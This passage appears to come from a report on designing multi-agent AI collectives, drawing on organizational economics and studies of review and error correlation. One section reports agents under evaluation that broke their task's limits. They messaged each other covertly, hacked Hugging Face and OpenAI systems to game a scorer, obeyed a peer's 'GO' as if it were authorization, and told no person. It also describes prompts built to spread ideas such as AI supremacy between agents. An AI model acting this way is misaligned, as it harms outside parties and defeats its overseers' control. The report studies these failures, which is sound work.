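| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a word that gets an early lead by chance soon fills most agents' memories. In a large group, chance matters less, and the result depends more on how the model responds to a mixed history. A developer can't learn this by asking one instance for its first choice, and a test with three instances may be a poor guide to how a thousand will behave. Flint and colleagues say that this kind of bias is not the same as misalignment with human values. Either word would have earned the agents full points, so the groups met the game's objective.

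### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation pursued a common aim that nobody had assigned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its products have. Most of the agents involved ran an internal research model. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and later into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

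Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The instructions required agents to use one specified weakness in a target program, but the agents came to share the aim of getting a pass from the automated scorer by other means. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

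Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active while it was growing, over 90 percent quickly joined. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

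One agent stopped because it thought the action was unauthorized. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the post as authorization and continued. The second agent was a peer with no authority to permit the action, and its post contained no information about what OpenAI wanted.

The agents also wrongly concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they repeated this on the board. OpenAI's version made no such check. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, yet they kept working on the attack.

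Other agents refused to take part. Peer pressure could also restrain an agent. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea after another objected. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person.

### Why so many joined

Peer influence is the most obvious explanation. Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Several of them believed they had already ruined that chance, so they were sacrificing less than it seems.

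The agents may also have been inclined to cheat before they met. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90 percent figure therefore describes a selected group from the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it.

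The agents' stated motives fit this explanation fairly well. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could receive several labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

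Training may also have taught the agents to defer to one another. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and communicate, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from this training. According to Anderson, OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work under a coordinator made them more willing to defer. An instance should usually accept work from its coordinator, but it has to tell the coordinator apart from any other agent that gives orders, which the agent that obeyed "GO" didn't do.

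All these causes could have worked together. An inclination to cheat would bring agents to the board, where example and deference would draw them into projects they wouldn't have started alone. To separate the causes, researchers could rerun the impossible tasks and give each agent the same discoveries without any sign that other agents had made or used them. If the agents went just as far, their peers had mainly supplied the means. Changing only the apparent sender of an instruction would test for deference.

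### How easily the spread can be reduced

Experiments suggest that a warning can prevent much of this influence. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve prompts that make an agent adopt an idea and pass it on. In one test, six agents shared a coding project, and one began with such a prompt. A prompt that promoted AI supremacy spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily.

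In another test, agents met in pairs and lost their context between meetings, so an idea survived only if an agent wrote it into its files. A short warning about self-spreading ideas protected agents almost completely, even when the researchers evolved new prompts to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the other agent to delete the idea. Agents with a task also spread ideas less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot to pass them on.

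It is better to give the warning early. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an established belief was harder to remove from a group than to keep out. A simple prior belief could make an agent anything from very receptive to completely closed to social input. Complete resistance would be a poor choice for a collective, though, because the hidden-profile tests show that its members need to accept facts from one another.

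After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It reports that the model's tendency to do so can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the setting, but the result does not show how much of the drop comes from weaker peer influence. OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible.

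Anderson concludes from Papadopoulos and colleagues' work that such spread is currently easy to reduce, but suggests that the ideas most likely to spread among real agents may be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A love of whales has nothing to do with a coding task, whereas the message board offered stuck agents help with something they already wanted. A warning about strange ideas might be less effective against useful ones.

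### Agreement and fidelity

Agreement is how far instances make the same choices or pursue the same aim, and fidelity is how well their choices serve the assigned objective. In the example with the old tests, two instances that follow only their own messages agree 58 percent of the time. Once a cascade has begun, all later instances agree, whether or not they are right. Instances can also agree on an aim without fidelity, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they agreed closely on an aim that their instructions ruled out.

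A developer can measure agreement from the instances' outputs alone, as the share of pairs that make the same choice. Copies of a model often make the same choices without influencing one another, so the developer should also run the instances separately, as Hashemi and colleagues did, and see how much agreement increases when they can observe each other.

High agreement can mean that errors go uncorrected. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports simulated decisions in which small models agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors, while large models agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent.

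A developer needs a standard from outside the group to measure whether the instances have kept their assigned objective. The developer can score the finished work against that objective, or give the original instructions to a judge who hasn't seen the group's discussion. To test peer influence directly, the developer can plant cases in which other instances depart from what the principal clearly asked for, and count how often each instance follows the principal.

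Low fidelity can come from missing information or from objective drift. Telling the instances what the principal wants helps to show which is the cause. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew the attack was outside their task, so missing information can't explain why they continued.

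## Central direction, local decisions and layers of management

A developer can keep instances consistent by having a coordinator make their decisions. In the two-module example, each instance would report its target and the coordinator would choose both settings. If the reports are exact, the expected loss is 2/3, the lowest possible, but the instances could achieve the same loss by exchanging reports and choosing their own settings. The two arrangements differ when the reports leave something out, because an instance that chooses its own setting still knows its target exactly.

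Suppose the targets are Gaussian and each instance can send only a short report:

| What each instance reports about its target | Loss if the coordinator chooses | Loss if each instance reads the other's report and chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether it is above or below the default | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Which of four ranges it is in | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Its exact value | 0.67 | 0.67 |

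If the reports leave a fraction S of each target's variance unexplained, the loss is 2/3 + 4S/3 with a coordinator and 2/3 + S/3 without one. A vague report therefore adds four times as much loss when a coordinator decides. With one-bit reports, the coordinator does worse than two instances that never communicate.

When all instances share one objective and read the same reports, the best local decisions are never worse than the best central ones. Each instance could work out what a central coordinator would have chosen and do that, or use its private knowledge to do better. A coordinator still saves reading. If fifty instances all read one another's reports, they read 2,450 in total, whereas a coordinator reads fifty and sends back fifty instructions.

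### Adapting or keeping to a plan

Instances can also stay consistent without any messages if they all follow a plan and ignore what they find. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) examines when this is better than letting employees adapt. One of its examples is an operating system in which one team writes the process manager and another writes the network access. Each team meets unforeseen problems, and each solution can make the modules harder to combine. The paper also cites a description of camera design at Kodak, where groups worked in parallel from the same basic design but made improvements without telling one another, so the parts didn't fit together.

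In their model, an organization has n tasks and gives each employee t of them. For each task, the employee chooses a main action to suit local facts, and those in charge of other tasks try to match it. An employee can coordinate his or her own tasks perfectly, but a message to someone else gets through only with probability p. The best main action moves from the default towards the local target by the fraction

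φ / (φ + β(n − t)(1 − p)),

where φ is the importance of suiting local facts and β the importance of matching other tasks. With two tasks, one per employee, equal weights and no messages, this gives the halfway rule from the two-module example. With twelve tasks, it gives one-twelfth, so specialized employees should almost ignore what they see.

Giving each employee more tasks allows more adaptation but reduces the benefits of specialization. For an AI instance, the drawback is a longer context. Better communication at first makes broad jobs more useful. With twelve tasks, equal weights and targets of variance 1, giving each instance six tasks instead of one reduces the loss per task by 0.06 if no messages arrive, by 0.15 if nine-tenths arrive, and by nothing if all arrive. When messages rarely arrive, the instances keep so close to the plan that there is little to coordinate. As messages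 become more reliable, the instances adapt more, and it becomes more useful for one instance to control several tasks.

The benefits also grow faster as jobs get broader. Without messages, going from one task to six saves 0.06 per task, but going from six to twelve saves 0.86. Dessein and Santos therefore expect organizations to be either rigid and specialized, or adaptive with broad jobs and a lot of communication, unless the drawbacks of broad jobs increase steeply. For language models, they may well increase steeply once a context becomes too long to use well. A mixture is also possible. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) finds that when attention is scarce, the best organization uses communication to coordinate only a few tasks and leaves the rest to the plan.

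All the employees in Dessein and Santos's model want the whole organization to succeed, so the trade-off applies even to instances with a shared objective.

### When managers favour their own divisions

In 1923, Alfred Sloan set up a committee at General Motors where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. The division managers kept full authority over their own operations. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) uses this case to question the common view that companies must centralize their decisions if they need close coordination.

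Their model has the same structure as the two-module example if each module bears half of the mismatch. Each manager gives weight λ to the results of his or her own division and 1 − λ to those of the other. At λ = 1/2, both share the company's objective, and at λ = 1, each cares only about one division. Messages are free and can be as precise as the sender likes, but nobody can check them. With targets drawn evenly from a fixed range, the expected losses are:

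| Weight on own division | Headquarters decides | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.60 | 0.703 | 0.696 |
| 0.75 | 0.737 | 0.741 |
| 1.00 | 0.769 | 0.822 |

A manager who favours one division exaggerates how unusual its circumstances are, so that others will adjust further towards it. When coordination matters more, headquarters imposes more of a compromise, and managers exaggerate more to counter it. If managers decide for themselves, a greater need for coordination makes them keener to match each other and more attentive to each other's messages, so they have less reason to exaggerate. Managers who are only slightly biased, with λ below 17/28 (about 0.61), therefore do better without headquarters however much coordination matters. Headquarters does better only when both the bias and the need for coordination are large enough.

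These results depend on managers having different interests. When managers share one objective, nobody gains by exaggerating, and both arrangements reach the lowest possible loss. But if reports are incomplete, local decisions have an advantage even when everyone shares the same objective.

An instance with a narrow ticket may fall between these cases if it works only for its own module but reports honestly. At λ = 1, two fully informed instances that choose for themselves lose 0.75, while a coordinator with the same facts loses 0.67. A coordinator can therefore correct narrow aims if the reports are honest and complete. The designer could also correct the tickets directly.

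Decisions that depend on local facts are not always best made locally. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) finds that stronger competition can favour centralization even though it makes adaptation more important.

### Sending difficult problems upwards

A coordinator can also answer questions instead of making every decision. In Luis Garicano's model, from *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a specialist, who solves some and passes the rarest further up. Each layer receives fewer problems than the one below it, so it needs fewer people. The organization saves on learning because only a few people need to learn to solve rare problems.

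Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight and passes the other two to a specialist. A specialist who spends six minutes on each question can answer 80 in an eight-hour day, enough for 40 workers. If better communication cuts this to three minutes, the specialist can support 80 workers, or the same 40 workers could learn less and each pass on four problems a day. In Garicano's model, when communication takes less time, workers learn less and ask more, and each specialist can support more of them. When learning is easier, workers solve more problems themselves.

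Dessein and Santos object that this kind of reasoning overlooks how better communication also encourages an organization to adapt more closely to local facts, which can make broad jobs more useful. In Garicano's model, a worker sends messages to ask how to solve a problem, while in Dessein and Santos's, a worker sends them to tell others what they need to match.

If the instances are all copies of one model, a specialist needs a different context from the others, such as the full documentation of the build system. A developer could also use a cheap model for routine work and an expensive one for difficult cases. Both designs depend on an instance recognizing when it can't solve a problem. An instance that confidently produces a wrong answer won't pass the problem on, however easy communication is.

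### How much of an intention survives

Instructions also have to pass down through the layers of management. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson assumed that each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intends. If each layer carries out nine-tenths, about 73 percent (0.9³) of the original intent remains after three layers.

This can limit a firm's size. Suppose each manager directs seven people. A worker who does exactly what the top manager intends produces 1, and each worker costs 0.7, including a share of the managers' pay.

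| Layers below the top | Workers in the lowest layer | Share of the intention that survives | Output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 81% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 343 | 73% | 9.9 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 66% | −105 |

Control loss compounds like information loss along a relay, but it also includes cases where workers understand an instruction and do something else.

In a collective, a coordinator can easily avoid some of this loss by copying the original brief exactly. If every instance reads that brief and misunderstands a tenth of it, the bottom layer still acts on about nine-tenths. But the loss compounds when each layer rewrites the brief for the next. That may have happened in the news task run by Shen and colleagues, where the client's 5 percent limit on misinformation became 20 percent in an agent's documentation.

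Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz replied to Williamson in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), arguing that the limit depends on how supervision works. If employees know when a supervisor is watching, they can work at those times and shirk at others. A supervisor who also shirks then watches less, so the people below work less, and the shortfall grows with each layer. If checks come without warning, employees have a reason to work all the time. The firm can then hold every layer to the same standard, and adding layers doesn't necessarily reduce effort.

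AI instances don't work for wages, so this result about effort may not apply to them directly. It does show that the share of the intention each layer preserves, nine-tenths in Williamson's example, isn't fixed. If a check against the original brief recovered half of what each layer would otherwise lose, about 86 percent of the intention would survive three layers instead of 73 percent.

### Five structures on six kinds of task

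Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, agents worked alone and a separate step combined their answers without checking them. In the other three, agents worked under a coordinator, debated as peers, or had a coordinator but also exchanged some messages directly. The paper's first version covered 180 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, and a 2026 revision extended this to 260. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest dated from 2025. Every structure had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than the single agent.

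The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how far three kinds of team were above or below it, as a percentage of that rate:

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
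| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The financial questions were well suited to being split among agents. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at effects on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of budget before it could explore any of them in depth.

To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In a team, the coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although all three could see the inventory and look up the recipe. The coordinator could have avoided this loss by giving one agent the whole job. Difficulty doesn't explain why the financial teams did so much better, since Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score.

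Averaged over all six benchmarks, the single agent succeeded 46.6 percent of the time, peers 47.7 percent, teams with a coordinator 46.3 percent and separate agents 37.0 percent. Peers and teams with a coordinator took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent, and teams with both a coordinator and direct messages took six times as many but succeeded only 45.2 percent of the time.

### A rule of thumb and its limits

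Kim and colleagues conclude that teams bring little or no gain once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistical result that gains shrink as the single agent improves does not pass all of their strictest checks. The result that does pass shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The last two benchmarks they added, on software issues and command-line tasks, provide better support. The 45 percent rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination had only 20 problems.

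The rule also has a large exception in financial analysis, where OpenAI's models averaged 46.5 percent alone and 79 percent with a coordinator. The threshold is probably a reasonable default for tasks that don't divide easily. If it holds for current models, which solve many more tasks alone, developers will less often need a team to raise accuracy. They may still want one to finish sooner or to cover more material than fits in one context.

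The paper's abstract reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are easy to misread. They are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that picks the best structure for 87 percent of held-out combinations within the benchmarks they studied, but it is much less reliable at predicting success rates on a new benchmark. Using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, the formula explains 36 percent of the variation in held-out results. Adding detailed measures of coordination raises this to only 37 percent.

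They also mixed strong and weak models in the web research task. For all three companies' models, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This seems to count against putting the best model at the top, as Garicano's hierarchy does. But these coordinators handed out all the work and combined the results, whereas Garicano's specialists see only the problems that others couldn't solve.

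### Assigning tasks in advance

A team can save time even when it doesn't raise accuracy. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured this with teams of one to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team worked on a programming project with twenty subtasks. In some projects eighteen of the subtasks were independent, and in others sixteen depended on one another.

Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, sets an upper limit on how much a team can speed up such a project. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can finish at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. Five agents could be up to 3.6 times as fast as one when p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast when p is 0.2.

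The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance to some teams and let others divide the work themselves:

| Median across all runs | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The teams that organized themselves were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's work or began a subtask before finishing the ones it depended on. They also spent more rounds talking without completing anything. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work that a slow one hadn't started.

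Mieczkowski and colleagues describe the first arrangement as centralized, but it had no coordinating agent. The researchers knew every dependency and divided the work in advance, so the comparison shows the value of a good plan but not the effort and mistakes involved in making one. Even with a plan, teams working on projects with many dependencies used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast.

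### Anthropic's game-building swarms

In a real project, the dependencies often become clear only as the work proceeds. Anthropic tested this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Each group worked for 12 hours under one of three prompts. The first told agents to form teams. The second specified which teams to form, such as programming, art direction and testing. The third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

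The prompts made little difference. Every game was bad, with a baffling interface and events that moved too fast for a human player. Naming a chief executive doesn't give that agent better information or taste, and it doesn't route the others' work through it. A small experiment in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. It varied which agent was formally accountable for the result. This mattered only when the procedure sent the work through that agent, and the best choice of agent differed between model families. The experiment had only about ten problems per condition, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

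The choice of model mattered much more in the game project. Anthropic tracked how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main code and how much they worked on shared files. An agent that wrote 90 percent of the only file it worked on would score 0.1 for sharing.

Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but they often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and merged few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while still doing a fair amount of work on shared files.

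Keeping to separate files can be a sensible way to divide a program, and it needs few messages. But a change only has to fit the existing code to be merged, so the game may still not work as a whole. Since all the games were poor, the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's closer collaboration led to a better product.

Self-organization worked better in Anthropic's search for security flaws, where one agent missing a flaw didn't spoil another's work. A group of 45 agents running Mythos Preview chose where to look and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, and the separate agents were limited to the core code. Within the core code, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods,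 so a developer could usefully run both.

### Matching the structure to the work

A single instance suits a job that fits in its context and in which each step depends on the last. In the Minecraft task, every kind of team did much worse than one agent. When a job is too large for one instance, the developer can still give tightly connected parts to the same instance. In Dessein and Santos's model, this is most worthwhile when local facts matter and communication is good but imperfect.

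If the parts of a task are separate and the developer knows how they fit together, assigning them in advance avoids most conflicts. If nobody knows which parts will be worth the effort, as in the search for security flaws, instances should be able to choose their own work, but they still need a shared record of who is doing what.

A coordinator is most useful when the facts fit in short reports and must be combined, as in financial analysis. It is less suitable when a decision depends on details that a report would leave out. The coordinator can then set the limits that affect other parts of the work and leave the remaining choices to the instance that sees the details. More layers of management may be necessary when one coordinator can't read all the reports, but every instance should still receive the original brief.

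The best structure can also change during a project. Carlini's instances worked well on separate tests but got in each other's way when they all worked on the Linux kernel. A developer who sees more abandoned changes, or more failures that cross from one part of the project to another, could put the affected parts under one instance and leave the rest of the collective as it is.

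## Review inside the collective

However a developer divides the work, instances will make mistakes, so many collectives have some instances check what others produce. If the author and the reviewer want the same thing, a review only has to catch errors. (Reviewers with interests of their own raise further problems.)

A reviewer can err by rejecting good work or by passing bad work. In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed how an organization's structure affects the trade-off between these errors. In what they call a hierarchy, work goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), they added committees, which can require any number of approvals, and weighed the benefit of further reviews against their cost.

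Suppose a reviewer passes 90 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad work, and a second reviewer is equally accurate but errs independently. If both must approve, 81 percent of good work (0.9 × 0.9) and 4 percent of bad work (0.2 × 0.2) gets through. If either approval is enough, only work that both reject is stopped, so 99 percent of good work and 36 percent of bad work gets through.

The better rule depends on how much of the work is good and what each error costs. Suppose there are 100 pieces of work, 80 of them good, and rejecting a good piece costs 1:

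| Rule | Good pieces rejected | Bad pieces passed | Loss if passing a bad piece costs 1 | Loss if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Both must approve | 15.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 18.4 |
| Either may approve | 0.8 | 7.2 | 8 | 29.6 |

If the penalty for passing a bad piece is 2.25, all three rules result in a loss of 17. With a higher penalty, it is best to require both approvals, and with a lower one, to accept either. A single reviewer is never the best choice unless reviewing itself takes substantial resources. The second reviewer only needs to read the 76 pieces the first one passed if both must approve, or the other 24 if either approval is enough.

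In a collective, the author can usually revise rejected work and resubmit it, so a wrong rejection does less harm than a firm's rejection of a good project. This favours requiring both approvals, at least for changes that are hard to undo.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

If two copies of a model always judge alike, the second changes nothing. Together they pass 90 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad work under either rule. Real reviewers usually fall somewhere between this and independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both reviewers accept something they should reject as

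p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each does so and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When both chances are 20 percent, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The same reasoning gives the other figures:

| Correlation between errors | Both must approve: good / bad work passed | Either may approve: good / bad work passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% / 4% | 99% / 36% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% / 12% | 94.5% / 28% |
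| 1 | 90% / 20% | 90% / 20% |

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured error correlations by having 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks. One task was to review 357 short programs, 157 of which had a planted fault. When the same model judged an item several times with some randomness, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Combining three such judgements by vote reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

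For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6 between the scores that Li and Hai assume lie behind the verdicts. For reviewers who pass 20 percent of bad work, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between the verdicts themselves, which is the figure used in the formula above, so two of them would both pass about 10 percent of bad work. By Li and Hai's formula, even an unlimited number of reviewers voting by majority would be wrong 14 percent of the time if each is right 80 percent of the time and the correlation between their scores is 0.6.

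Other studies found similar correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many sentences that people disagreed about. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judge configurations to validate labels for online shopping, reports correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. That panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it still did better than any single member.

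Better models may not make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. This agreement was more common among the more accurate models.

Results are better for newer models that check agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding. Overlap isn't the same measure as correlation, but if it means the share of errors made by either of two reviewers that both make, and each is wrong a fifth of the time, these figures correspond to correlations below 0.2.

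A developer who knows how harmful each of the two errors is can set the number of required approvals accordingly. In Li and Hai's data, doing this instead of always using a majority cut the average loss by 13 percent, and also accounting for correlations between reviewers' errors brought the reduction to 16 percent. If errors are more strongly correlated on bad work than on good, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by a smaller majority.

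### A different model or a better one

A reviewer from another model family should share fewer errors with the author or the other reviewer, but a more accurate reviewer may help more. In the example, each reviewer passes 20 percent of bad work, and with a correlation of 0.36, both pass the same 9.8 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but having each reviewer pass only 15 percent of bad work lowers it to 6.8 percent.

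Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families rather than the same family. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

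*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides more support for using different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. Reviewers looked for the errors without seeing the conversation that produced the piece. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But GPT-5.4 found more errors than Opus when each reviewed alone, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come mostly from adding a better reviewer. The scoring was automatic and may have missed some correct findings, particularly by Opus, which often wrote in English about errors described in Korean.

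Changing a reviewer's context seems to affect its findings less than changing the model does. When Opus reviewed the work in the original session and in a new one, the findings overlapped by about 60 percent, much the same as between two reviews under the same conditions. The overlap between Opus and the other models was 37 to 46 percent.

A larger model is not always a better reviewer either. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 claims and a fixed set of evidence for each. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while one with 27 billion from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger model more often labelled the evidence insufficient. For example, it did not confirm that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the evidence described the crime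 and sentence but did not name the men. A reviewer this strict may be useful before an irreversible change, but in routine work it sends back many good pieces.

Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A developer can ask two reviewers separately whether a change keeps memory use within the limit and whether it exceeds the limit. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. The check misses cases where both accept the false statement and reject the true one.

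### Rereading and new evidence

Ao and colleagues' theorem about delegation also applies to review. A reviewer who only rereads the same material can't improve on the best decision the material allows, but a test or an outside check can, because it adds information.

A test can be more useful than a second reviewer even if it catches fewer faults. In the earlier example, one reviewer passes 72 good pieces and 4 bad ones. A second, independent reviewer would stop 3.2 of the bad pieces but also 7.2 of the good ones. Suppose a test stops half of the bad pieces and none of the good ones. If passing a bad piece counts as a loss of 4 and stopping a good one as a loss of 1, the second reviewer reduces the total loss from 24 to 18.4, and the test reduces it to 16.

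New material helps only if it is relevant to the decision. In the general-knowledge test by Ao and colleagues, access to Wikipedia didn't help a single agent, and it made no difference whether two agents both searched Wikipedia or one searched academic papers instead.

The theorem applies to ideal readers, but real reviewers overlook things. An ideal reader with the code and a full description of the machine could even predict the result of every test. Rereading can reduce avoidable loss, though not information loss. In the fact-checking experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter model read the same evidence five times in different orders and took a majority vote, which raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196. In Song's experiment, a second fresh review by Opus raised the number of planted errors found from 56 to 64 of 150.

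Li and Hai found that repeated judgements by one model gained almost nothing, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the result above. Their models gave a yes-or-no verdict on a short item, which may hardly vary from one attempt to the next. Finding errors in a long document is more of a search, and a second search can find something the first one missed.

The second reading should probably start in a new session. When Song had Opus review its work again in the same session, Opus found 22.7 percent of the planted errors, down from 28.3 percent the first time, and a larger share of the errors it reported matched none of the planted ones.

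### When to ask a person

Ao and colleagues also prove that a collective should send a case to a person when the expected loss from acting on the available information is greater than the expected loss from review, which includes the reviewer's time, any delay and the mistakes the reviewer may miss.

Suppose an instance wants to change a database. If the change is wrong, repairs will take 500 minutes. A person needs 10 minutes to review the change and catches nine out of ten mistakes. If there is a 3 percent chance that the change is wrong, acting without review has an expected loss of 0.03 × 500 = 15 minutes. Review has an expected loss of 10 + 0.03 × 0.1 × 500 = 11.5 minutes, so the instance should ask for it. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is 10 minutes without review and 11 with it, so the instance should go ahead. The two options are equal when the chance of a mistake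 is about 2.2 percent.

A test can make the review unnecessary. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 3 percent, and the instance runs a test that detects half of all mistakes and never fails on a correct change. If the change passes, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 1.5 percent. Acting now then has an expected loss of 7.6 minutes, compared with 10.8 minutes for review.

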